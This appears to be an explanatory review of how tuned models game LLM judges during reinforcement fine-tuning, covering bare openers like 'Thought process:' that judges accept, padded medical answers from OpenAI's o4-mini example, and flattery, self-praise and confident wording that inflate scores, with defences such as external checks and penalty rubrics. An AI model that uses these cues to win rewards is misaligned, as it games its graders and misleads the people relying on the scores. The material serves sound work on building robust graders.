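In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Zhao and colleagues wrote that they had seen the largest Qwen models doing this. In the latest version, they write that they sometimes saw it in Claude 4 and rarely in other models, and they now present their account of large judges as a hypothesis.

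Their main evidence comes from deleting the question from the judge's prompt, so that the judge has nothing to solve. The table shows the average false positive rate over the ten strings, in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
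| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

The mathematics results fit the hypothesis well. The NaturalReasoning results don't, because Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty answers when it had no question to solve. LLaMA3-8B also fits poorly, because it accepted 82% of empty answers on AIME, and a model that small and old can't have solved most of those problems. Solving the question may be one cause among several.

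*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis about a judge that grades answers to questions about images. The judge normally extracts values from the response, and a program checks them. When the researchers removed the program, the judge's accuracy on ordinary responses stayed at 95.3%, but it credited 15.1% of responses that contained no final answer. They suspect that a judge with access to the image infers the right answer and fills it in.

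The evidence is stronger on how the false positive rate varies with model size than on why it varies. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The false positive rate was lowest at 0.5B, rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. The pattern held on all five benchmarks.

The 0.5B model's low rate doesn't make it a good judge, since it barely agreed with GPT-4o on real answers. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it compares strings literally, that the 1.5B and 3B models respond to loose similarities without checking details, and that the 7B and 14B models can compare answers carefully but don't yet tend to solve the problem themselves. They didn't test these three parts of their account.

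They also recommend mid-sized models as judges, based only on the Qwen2.5 family. The LLaMA3 results contradict this advice. The 8B LLaMA3 model accepted 76.9% of empty answers, almost as many as the 70B model.

### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues propose fixing this by including answers that contain no solution in the judge's training data. They started with the 160,000 graded answers that had been used to turn Qwen2.5-7B into Multi-sub RM. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, typically an opener such as "we need to find the mode, median, and average." They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, added them to the original set, and fine-tuned the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 on the result. They call the new judges Master-RMs.

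The 7B version accepted the ten empty answers 0.1% of the time on average, and 2.9% in its worst case. The 32B version accepted them 0.8% of the time on average, and 5.4% in its worst case. None of the ten strings appeared in the added data, so the judges hadn't memorised them.

Most of the improvement came before the repair, though. Untuned Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6%, and Multi-sub RM, trained on the original 160,000 examples without the fragments, accepted 1.1%. Adding the fragments reduced that to 0.1% and lowered the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%.

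The repair did little harm to ordinary grading. On 500 answers that five of the researchers graded by hand, Master-RM-7B agreed with their grades at a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM and 0.80 for untuned Qwen2.5-7B.

Fine-tuning a judge can make it easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to check mathematical answers, which raised its precision and recall. Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit this checker when trained with it, but had not exploited the less accurate original. The researchers later found that empty characters and garbled text easily fooled every checker they tested that wrote out its reasoning, fine-tuned or not.

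As Gupta and Joshi note, Zhao and colleagues tested the Master-RMs only on fixed sets of answers and never used one to train a model. Gupta and Joshi's review describes a related repair, in which researchers fine-tuned a judge on strings that had fooled it. Using the repaired judge in training prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original. Strings from a new search still fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The review also covers other deliberate attacks on judges, some of which succeed more often than Zhao and colleagues' ten strings.

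### Judges released since

*CARE* (2026), which studies how to combine several judges' verdicts, repeated part of the experiment on Multi-subject RLVR. Its panels had 11 to 20 models, each with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A majority vote accepted "Thought process:" 67.4% of the time and "Solution" 55.8% of the time, and it accepted every string tested at least 44% of the time. Adding more small judges therefore offers little protection, because they tend to make the same mistake. A method that estimates the judges' shared biases cut the rate to zero for two of the six strings but left the other four between 37% and 50%.

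There appears to be no published replication on judges released in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *HandsOnAid* (2026), which evaluated a first-aid assistant using Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 as judges. It added 45 control answers to the real ones, and some of these controls sounded clear but didn't help. All four judges scored every control within its expected range. This is mildly encouraging, but the unhelpful controls were full answers rather than bare openers, and their expected range went up to 3 out of 5. Current judges may well no longer pass a lone colon, but customers can't assume so, particularly if their provider still offers GPT-4o.

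### What a customer can do with a hosted judge

Zhao and colleagues repair the judge by fine-tuning it on truncated answers, but a customer who uses `score_model` or the Bedrock console can only prompt the judge. A customer who writes a Lambda function could have it call a Master-RM running elsewhere. But a Master-RM only gives a yes or no on whether an answer matches a reference, so it can't replace a judge that scores by rubric.

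The obvious substitute is an instruction in the judge's prompt. Zhao and colleagues' prompt already told the judge to answer NO if the solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous", but the rates in the first table were measured with that instruction in place. A more specific instruction might work better, such as telling the judge to copy out the final answer first and to give zero if it can't find one. No one seems to have tested this against the ten strings.

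Asking the judge to reason before it decides doesn't reliably fix this either. Zhao and colleagues combined step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over five replies. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on Multi-subject RLVR but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. They didn't run this test on GPT-4o, so it's unclear whether the reasoning steps in a `score_model` reply help or hurt.

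Leaving the question out of the template is more promising for mathematics and other tasks with short, self-contained reference answers. OpenAI's Copernicus example does this, perhaps by accident. Zhao and colleagues warn against it for general reasoning, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

The most reliable way to catch empty answers is a check that runs outside the judge. If the task requires a line beginning "Final answer:", a few lines of Python can return 1 when that line exists and has text after the label, and 0 otherwise. If a multigrader or Lambda function then takes the lower of that result and the judge's score, a bare "Thought process:" scores 0 even when the judge gives it full marks. For open-ended answers with no fixed final line, a minimum of perhaps 20 words would exclude all ten strings, though setting it high would reward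 padding.

*Gaia2* (2026), a paper about a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to pass them. The researchers stopped this exploit by adding one general check on style, without retraining the judge. Such rules address only the failure they describe. For example, a rule against empty answers does not address partial credit for substantive ones.

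The rates vary so much by judge, wording and subject that a customer learns more from testing the chosen judge than from any published figure. Running the ten strings through the judge with 200 of the customer's own prompts takes 2,000 judge calls. A single training pass over the same prompts, with 16 answers each, would take 3,200.

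## Padding and length

A padded answer is harder to detect than an empty one because much of the added material may be true and relevant. The best-documented case on a hosted service comes from *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a tutorial in OpenAI's developer cookbook. OpenAI asked o4-mini for a single phrase, but the model learned during training to write treatment plans.

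### OpenAI's one-phrase medical task

OpenAI took 100 training questions and 100 test questions from a public set of medical problems. Each question described a patient, and o4-mini had to reply with "exactly one phrase" naming the most likely outcome or phenomenon. The reference answers were just as short, such as "aspirin" or "acute rheumatic fever".

The first grader was code that gave 85% of the score for word overlap with the reference answer and 15% for an exact match. The reward stagnated, so OpenAI switched to a `score_model` grader with GPT-4.1 as judge. Its rubric had five rules, and the judge had to add up the points for every rule that applied and keep the total between 0 and 1.

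The tuned model's scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, without any improvement in clinical accuracy. It had started adding synonyms, doses and full management plans to its answers. When the reference answer was "aspirin", it wrote "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin" and then added more. When the reference answer was to continue unfractionated heparin, it also recommended starting warfarin and explained how long to overlap the two drugs.

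The instruction to give one phrase was in the tuned model's prompt but not in the judge's. The judge, GPT-4.1, received only the rubric, the reference answer and the tuned model's answer. None of the five rules penalized extra material, so ignoring the instruction did not lower the score.

### How padding can collect more points

OpenAI doesn't give the judge's scores for individual padded answers, so the sums below are only an illustration. They apply the five rules to the aspirin example, with two possible readings of the exact answer.

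| Rule | Points | "aspirin", narrow reading | "aspirin", broad reading | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 | – | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Same disease family | +0.35 | – | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Partial overlap of terms | +0.15 | – | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | | **0.15** | **1.00** | **0.85** |

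On the narrow reading, a word isn't a synonym of itself and a full match isn't a partial one, so the exact answer scores only 0.15. The padded answer can score 0.85 if the judge accepts "chewable aspirin 325 mg" as a synonym and counts nitroglycerin, another heart drug, as part of the same family. On the broad reading, an exact match also satisfies the weaker rules, so the exact answer scores 0.15 higher than the padded one. A judge that read both answers narrowly might give each 0.15.

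Even on the broad reading, padding raises the expected score when the model is uncertain. Suppose the correct answer is either heparin or warfarin, which both prevent clots. A correct single guess scores 1.00, a wrong one scores 0.35 for naming a drug in the same family, and an answer with both drugs scores 0.85. Naming both has the higher expected score unless the model assigns one drug a probability above 77%. At 50%, a single guess scores 0.675 on average, so naming both gains 0.175.

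### The second grader

OpenAI's second grader kept GPT-4.1 as judge but replaced the sum with a choice of one level:

| Level | Relation to the reference answer | Clinical score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same concept or accepted synonym | 1.00 |
| 2 | Same concept, minor modifier differs | 0.85 |
| 3 | Same disease or drug family, wrong subtype | 0.45 |
| 4 | Same organ system, different disease or treatment | 0.30 |
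| 5 | Partly similar mechanism | 0.10 |
| 6 | Unrelated | 0.00 |

The clinical score makes up 90% of the total. The other 10% is lexical similarity, based on how many character changes it takes to turn one answer into the other. The judge deducts 0.05 if the answer omits an important modifier such as "acute", and gives unrelated answers zero. The prompt contains seven worked examples.

Padding now costs something, though not much. The aspirin answer quoted above has 47 characters, of which the reference accounts for seven, so its lexical similarity is about 0.15. It would score 0.915 at level 1 or 0.78 at level 2, compared with 1.00 for "aspirin". The prompt still has no rule against extra material. If the judge places a list of two drugs at level 2, a model that is 50% sure still gains by listing both, because a single guess would average only about 0.71. (This, too, is an illustrative calculation.)

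OpenAI trained o4-mini with this grader and then used the same grader to score three runs of each model on the test questions:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned o4-mini | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 |
| Untuned o4-mini | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 |
| o3 | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 |

OpenAI calls this a gain of about five points in accuracy, but the figures are average scores from GPT-4.1, the same judge used to train the model. They can't show whether the model's clinical answers improved or it got better at earning high scores from that judge. OpenAI reports no human evaluation. It used o3 to help design the grader and to spot-check its scores, and says that expert review is essential. The gain is also smaller than the 6.4-point spread between o3's best and worst runs on the same questions.

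OpenAI writes that some verbosity remained, and that scoring penalised longer answers even when they were correct. But the scores it prints beside its examples appear to come from the original string-matching code. They run to many decimal places, although the second prompt has the judge round to three. They also fit the code's formula: for example, "acute rheumatic fever" followed by its cause scored 0.85, which is what the code gives an answer that contains every word of the reference but doesn't match it exactly.

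If so, the same data provide a rough check that doesn't depend on GPT-4.1. In the first run, 20 of the tuned model's 100 answers matched the reference exactly, compared with about 24 for the untuned model. The difference is too small to be strong evidence, and exact matching misses valid synonyms. Still, these counts give no sign that training made the model better at producing the required phrase.

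### Why longer answers score higher

The simplest reason for padding is that a longer answer has more chances to match what the grader rewards. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a study of emotion recognition, found this with a metric that compared lists of emotion words. The metric did not penalize synonyms, and each added word might match the reference, so the model learned to produce long lists.

An answer can raise its rubric score by covering more criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Across 4,000 answers, the correlation between length and meeting a criterion was 0.525 for criteria that required including something and practically zero for those about avoiding errors or unwanted content.

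A correlation between length and score doesn't prove that judges reward length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and grade one another's work. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. But models that wrote longer answers did not generally score higher than other models. The judges seem to have rewarded answers for covering the rubric, which often takes more words.

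Length can also look like effort. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, found a correlation of 0.60 between length and score when the model had no information about the user. Without that information, the model filled its answers with hedges, loosely related facts and offers to clarify. The correlation disappeared when the model had relevant information.

Judges notice omissions more easily than errors, because they can find an omission by checking the answer against the rubric but often have to know the subject to find a false statement. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a related weakness in judges that compare answers about images. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative-looking answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but only slightly above chance when the researchers raised that share to 50%.

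### How strong the bias is in recent judges

Earlier research found that model judges fairly consistently prefer longer answers. Studies from 2023 and 2024, summarised in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), found that GPT-4 tended to choose the longer of two comparable answers, sometimes even when the longer one was wrong. *AudioJudge* (2025) found the same preference in every model it tested on pairs of equally rated spoken answers.

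More recent results vary by judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs of answers in which one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The table shows the share of pairs in which each judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
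| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, GPT-4o's result is a difference of two verdicts, so the model is effectively neutral. Claude's preference for shorter answers is based on six verdicts. Soumik also tried several ways of prompting the judges and combining their verdicts, but none reduced the bias in all models.

Some learned reward models, which give a score without a written judgment, now favor shorter answers over longer ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of these models on arithmetic solutions. Four did better when the correct solution was the concise one. The fifth, an older model called DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one.

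Results from essay scoring are similar. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models erred mainly by scoring more strictly than human raters, not by rewarding length. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) padded responses to test an automated scoring system. Duplicating a response lowered its score by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and restating the task had almost no effect.

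Recent judges may therefore resist pure filler better than older ones did. But the padding in OpenAI's case included doses and extra drugs, which were new, relevant-looking content of the kind Soumik's expansions deliberately left out. Soumik's judges also compared two answers side by side, whereas a `score_model` judge scores one at a time. So GPT-4o's neutral result in that test doesn't show that it would resist padding during training.

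Training doesn't always make answers longer. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a study of rubrics for health questions, reports that the original model's answers averaged 683 tokens, and that training with the study's rubrics shortened them to 364. Training with human-written rubrics shortened them to 425.

### Length penalties

The most direct defence is to lower the reward for long answers, but the way this is done affects task performance. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared subtracting a length penalty from the reward with multiplying the reward by a length factor. Subtracting the penalty reduced performance at every strength tested, while performance kept improving with the multiplied reward.

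The GRPO formula suggests one reason. Suppose the tuned model writes eight answers to a hard question and all score zero. Subtracting a length penalty makes the rewards differ only by length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into a full-strength update. The model learns to give shorter wrong answers. Multiplying the scores by a length factor instead leaves all eight at zero, so there is no update.

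A limit on length can also hide padding. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrote video-search queries and learned to append clauses covering several possible meanings. The system cut off each query at a maximum length before scoring it, so anything beyond the limit had no effect on the reward. The researchers added two multipliers, one that shrank the reward as a query exceeded a target length and another that penalised any query the system cut.

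*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that response length grew without limit when the researchers removed their length penalty, but stayed stable with it. Under standard GRPO, which lacked the rubric rewards, responses shrank almost to nothing.

A length penalty can also remove useful work. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reduced the reward once a model's reasoning passed 8,000 tokens and cut it to zero at 16,000. Rubric-based training without the penalty raised the model's benchmark score from 22.8 to 24.6. With the penalty, the score fell from 22.8 to 20.91.

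*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with a reward that added up separately judged criteria, and the model's answers became about four times as long. The tuned model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers then halved the maximum response length and trained again:

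| Model | Coverage of detailed criteria | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained with summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same reward, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |

Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that the researchers kept out of training. The new answers were 42% shorter but recovered only 1.1 of the 28.1 appropriateness points lost. When the judge used the same criteria but gave one score for the whole checklist, appropriateness rose to 36.7. In this experiment, length was mostly a symptom of what the reward encouraged. That supports OpenAI's decision to replace its additive rules, although these scores came from a different judge model and the experiment didn't use a hosted service.

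### Length-controlled scoring

Researchers can also adjust for length after scoring. The best-known example, the length-controlled win rate for the AlpacaEval benchmark, fits a statistical model of the judge's preferences and removes the part that depends on length. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, this brought the results closer to a ranking based on human votes.

*NoeVera* (2026), an evaluation of a research assistant, applies a similar correction to rubric scores. It estimates how scores vary with length within tasks, then calculates what each system would have scored at 1,240 words. The adjustment changed scores by less than 0.01 and left the rankings unchanged.

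A statistical correction for length is more useful for checking a tuned model than for training one. If good answers in the sample also tend to be longer, the correction can remove some of their real advantage. It would also have done little to fix OpenAI's first rubric, which could give an exact one-word answer 0.15. But if most of a tuned model's gain over the untuned model disappears after the correction, a customer can treat that as a warning sign, and someone should read the added text.

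### Explicit limits

Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't enforce a length limit in the tuned model's prompt unless the grader checks it. In OpenAI's case, the prompt included an instruction to write one phrase, but the model learned to ignore it. The customer could repeat the instruction in the judge's prompt, but there seems to be no controlled test of how well that continues to work during training.

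Code can count words more reliably than a judge can. For a task with short reference answers, a Python grader or Lambda function could calculate:

**length factor = the smaller of 1 and (allowed words ÷ words in the answer)**

The final reward would be the judge's score multiplied by this factor. If the customer allows three words more than the reference, the limit for "aspirin" is four words. The seven-word answer quoted earlier gets a factor of 4/7, which cuts its score from 0.85 to 0.49. That is well below the 1.00 that "aspirin" earns on the broad reading of the first rubric, but above the 0.15 that "aspirin" earns on the narrow reading. The customer has to make sure the exact answer gets full marks before adding a penalty.

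The same formula works less well for open-ended answers, because the right length varies by prompt. A customer could set a generous limit for each prompt and store it in the training file with the reference answer. This would keep answers from growing indefinitely without pushing them all towards the same length.

### When length is a real gain

Some questions need long answers. Soumik's test included 25 pairs of a complete answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length, and the judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. A length penalty strong enough to cancel every advantage of length would reverse many of these correct choices.

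The value of length also depends on the task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with summed criteria raised the 4B model's score from 51.8 to 62.9 on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions where broad coverage is part of the goal. Two judges with no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in writing, but both preferred the untrained model's in medicine.

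After training with the second grader, OpenAI's tuned model used an average of 1,820 reasoning tokens per question, up from 424. The judge never received this reasoning, so its length, unlike the answer's, can't have directly affected the scores. The extra tokens may have helped the model reach better answers, but they also made each answer more expensive.

The most direct way to test whether the added material in a tuned model's answer helps the reader is to have experts compare the full answer with a version that omits the material, without telling them which is which. If they prefer the full version, the extra length is useful. In OpenAI's task, the shorter version would be better by definition because the customer wanted one phrase.

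## Confident tone and self-praise

Unlike padding, tone can raise an answer's score without changing its content. Researchers have studied four cues that can do this: assertive wording without hedges such as "I think", praise of the user, praise of the answer itself, and signs of authority such as citations or technical terms.

A model can easily produce all four, and a judge has some reason to treat each as a sign of quality. People who know a subject often state things plainly, cite sources and use its vocabulary. Praise of the user looks like courtesy. Praise of the answer ("this response is complete and accurate") looks like the result of checking it. None of the experiments below ran on a hosted training service, but several used GPT-4o as a judge.

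### Planting the cue in the worse answer

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For each cue, a language model rewrote both answers, removing the cue from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs, and the researchers dropped any in which it did not rank the better answer higher. For eight of the judges, the table shows the percentage of correctly ranked pairs that the judge got wrong after the rewrite.

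| Judge | Assertive wording (351 pairs) | Flattery or agreement (295) | Citations (380) | Specific details and terms (362) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| o4-mini | 10.3 | 14.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7 | 26.9 | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 27.6 | 20.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3 | 39.7 | 28.2 | 45.5 |
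| Prometheus-7B | 68.4 | 45.4 | 62.5 | 68.6 |

Prometheus, the worst of the eight, is a model that its developers fine-tuned specifically to evaluate answers.

For the strongest judges, these rates probably overstate the bias. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs but from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by about 22 points.

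Earlier work had found the same cues but isolated their effects less well. Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that fake citations could sway judges. CALM, a set of tests by Ye and colleagues (2024), counted how often a judge changed its verdict but didn't measure whether the first verdict was right. Zhou and colleagues point out that CALM therefore can't separate bias from ordinary error.

### Hedged and unhedged versions of one answer

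*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested hedging more directly. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a response, and had to mark the response correct or incorrect. Each response came in three versions: plain, strengthened ("I am confident that...") and hedged. These are GPT-4o's results on 844 correct and 156 incorrect responses written by GPT-4:

| Wording | Correct responses accepted | Incorrect responses accepted |
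|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.7% | 17.9% |
| Strengthened | 91.2% | 16.7% |
| Hedged | 73.7% | 11.4% |

GPT-4o scored confident-sounding answers slightly lower here, and it penalized expressions of doubt more. With this judge and a yes-or-no reward, a model that is right half the time would average 0.55 with plain answers and 0.43 with hedged ones. Hedging lowers the average reward at every level of uncertainty, because it lowers the reward for both right and wrong answers.

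Some of the hedges were strong, such as the opening "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could take for a refusal. On a sample of 100 responses, though, human graders were almost as accurate on the hedged versions (87.0%) as on the plain ones (87.3%).

The size of the effect depends on the judge and the responses being judged. Hedging the same correct responses lowered Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate from 95.0% to 47.8% but slightly raised GPT-4 Turbo's, from 86.5% to 88.5%. For correct responses from another system, Microsoft's New Bing, hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate only from 88.9% to 82.3%.

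*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that is closer to rubric scoring. Seven models graded answers to job interview questions on a five-point rubric. Each of the 100 questions had a hedged and a confident answer with equivalent content, and each model graded 20 simulated ten-question interviews in each style. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61. If the scale were converted to run from 0 to 1, the gap would be about 0.17.

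The judges' explanations revealed little about the cause. In a sample of interviews, they cited missing detail in 90% of the hedged interviews and 80% of the confident ones, although the detail was the same. A customer who read such explanations in a `steps` field might conclude that the tuned model needed to give more detail. Still, an interviewer may reasonably want candidates to sound sure of themselves, so some of the gap could reflect a fair reading of the task.

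### Praise of the user

For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They produced two versions of an answer to each question, one rewritten to flatter the user and agree with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

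That seems to conflict with the 8.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first table, probably because the two studies used different kinds of pairs. Zhou and colleagues put the flattery in a clearly worse answer, and Claude usually still judged it worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to keep everything else equal, so flattery could determine which answer the judge preferred. (The match wasn't perfect, because agreeing with an opinion changes the content as well as the tone.) GRPO also gives a small bias the most influence when answers are nearly tied, so a judge that rarely prefers a flattering bad answer could still train a model to flatter.

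If the judge's template omits the user's message, the judge can detect that the answer agrees with someone but not whether the agreement is deserved.

### Experts, citations and technical terms

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added a line such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly" to wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Judges scored each solution from 0 to 5. The main comparison covers 24 combinations of four judges and six benchmarks. The expert line raised the average score in 18 of them, by an average of 2.5% in those 18. A compliment to the judge raised the average score in 16, by an average of 1.2%. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the 14 judges in the full study.

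These effects are small compared with the judges' ordinary mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B scored the wrong solutions at about 3.5 out of 5 on most benchmarks, even without persuasive language. But a 2.5% change in a score of 3.5 is about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to matter when two answers are nearly tied.

Citations have a further advantage over other cues: a `score_model` judge can't look them up, so an invented reference looks as good as a real one unless the judge happened to learn the relevant literature in training.

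Some of the bias toward technical vocabulary may come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the human preference data behind four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models trained on this data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs about jargon.

Rubric judges may respond more to the particular term a criterion mentions than to jargon in general. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them with the rubric. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4, and a plain paraphrase raised it by 1.0.

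### What models learned without prompting

The evidence above is about judges rather than the models trained on their scores. The best-known report of a model picking up such habits by itself is *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, by Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, with more than 10,000 rubrics. In the early stages, which covered only a few skills at a time, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and rewards rose sharply without real improvement.

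To find out why, they sorted the recurring patterns in sampled answers that had received abnormally high rewards. The rubric they wrote in response targets two habits, opening with praise of the question ("This is a great question") and commenting favourably on the answer itself. Their examples include promising a "well-structured and comprehensive response" in the introduction and noting that the answer follows "the latest guidelines". They don't report how often either habit appeared or how much it raised the score.

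Other work offers some independent support. Mahmoud and colleagues cite He and colleagues, who saw models write long self-evaluations that fooled rubric judges. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run in which the model increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when the required derivation was missing. The CHERRL runs differ because Wang and colleagues deliberately injected the biases.

Controlled evidence that ordinary judges reward self-praise is more limited than the evidence for the other cues. In the closest test, Hwang and colleagues added another line, which mentions "the effort I made to align this solution with proper reasoning". It raised scores in 23 of the 24 combinations, by 2.3% on average.

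Several studies have measured how hedging and appeals to authority bias judges, but no published run appears to show a tuned model dropping its hedges or inventing experts because an unmodified rubric judge rewarded it. GPT-4o's treatment of doubt makes it quite likely that a tuned model would drop its hedges. Testing this would require counting hedges across training checkpoints and comparing the counts with accuracy.

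### The penalty rubric

Huang and colleagues defend against the two habits with a separate prompt that asks a language model to look only for them. The model first checks whether the answer's opening sentence praises the user's question. "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" passes because it praises the field rather than the question. The model then checks the rest of the answer for favourable remarks about the answer itself. Any answer with either habit gets a reward of zero, regardless of its other merits.

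The researchers added this filter to all later stages of training and report that runs became more stable and could continue for longer, without the reward spikes that had made earlier runs useless. But they give no figures comparing runs with and without the filter. The later stages also used different tasks and rubrics, which may explain some of the improvement.

A score of 0 is a strong signal under GRPO. If two of eight equally good answers open with praise and score 0 while the others score 0.60, the two get an advantage of −1.73, the reverse of what the padded answers got in the earlier example. If all eight open with praise, they all score 0 and there is no update, so the penalty works best before the habit becomes universal.

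A customer could copy this filter on a hosted service by giving its prompt to a second `score_model` grader that returns 0 or 1, and multiplying the result by the main score. A Lambda function could do the same with two judge calls. The filter relies on a model's judgment, so it will sometimes miss a paraphrase or give a good answer a zero, even though Huang and colleagues call it deterministic. A Python check for common openings would be more consistent but easier to get around.

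### Penalties that also remove honest doubt

A carelessly written rule against self-assessment will also penalise hedges, because a hedge is a remark about the answer too. Huang and colleagues avoid this by counting only favourable remarks. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot's technical report on its own model, describes training rubrics that forbid opening compliments and any sentence explaining why the response is good. It warns that, in practice, these rules also penalised disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", while another part of the rubric rewarded single, decisive answers. It says the model may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty, but does not measure this effect.

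Retraining a judge to resist these cues can bias it against them. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs in which the worse answer carried one of their cues. Among pairs it judged correctly in their original form, its overall error rate on the rewritten versions fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. But the retrained judge was more accurate on rewritten pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%), which suggests it had partly learned to treat the cue as a sign of a bad answer. If used in training, such a judge might mark down a correct answer for sounding confident.

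### A hedged right answer and a confident wrong one

The bicarbonate question shows how much depends on the criterion. The reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq, and the full 780 mEq is the mistake. Suppose the tuned model produces these three answers:

- **Hedged and right:** "I'm not certain, but it may be safest to start with about 150 mEq."
- **Confident and wrong:** "Give the full 780 mEq over the first four hours."
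- **Confident and right:** "Start with about 150 mEq."

The first rubric has one criterion, "the answer is professional and clear". The second adds "recommends starting with about 150 mEq". The style scores below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Professional and clear | Right dose | Average of the two | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged and right | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
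| Confident and wrong | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Confident and right | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

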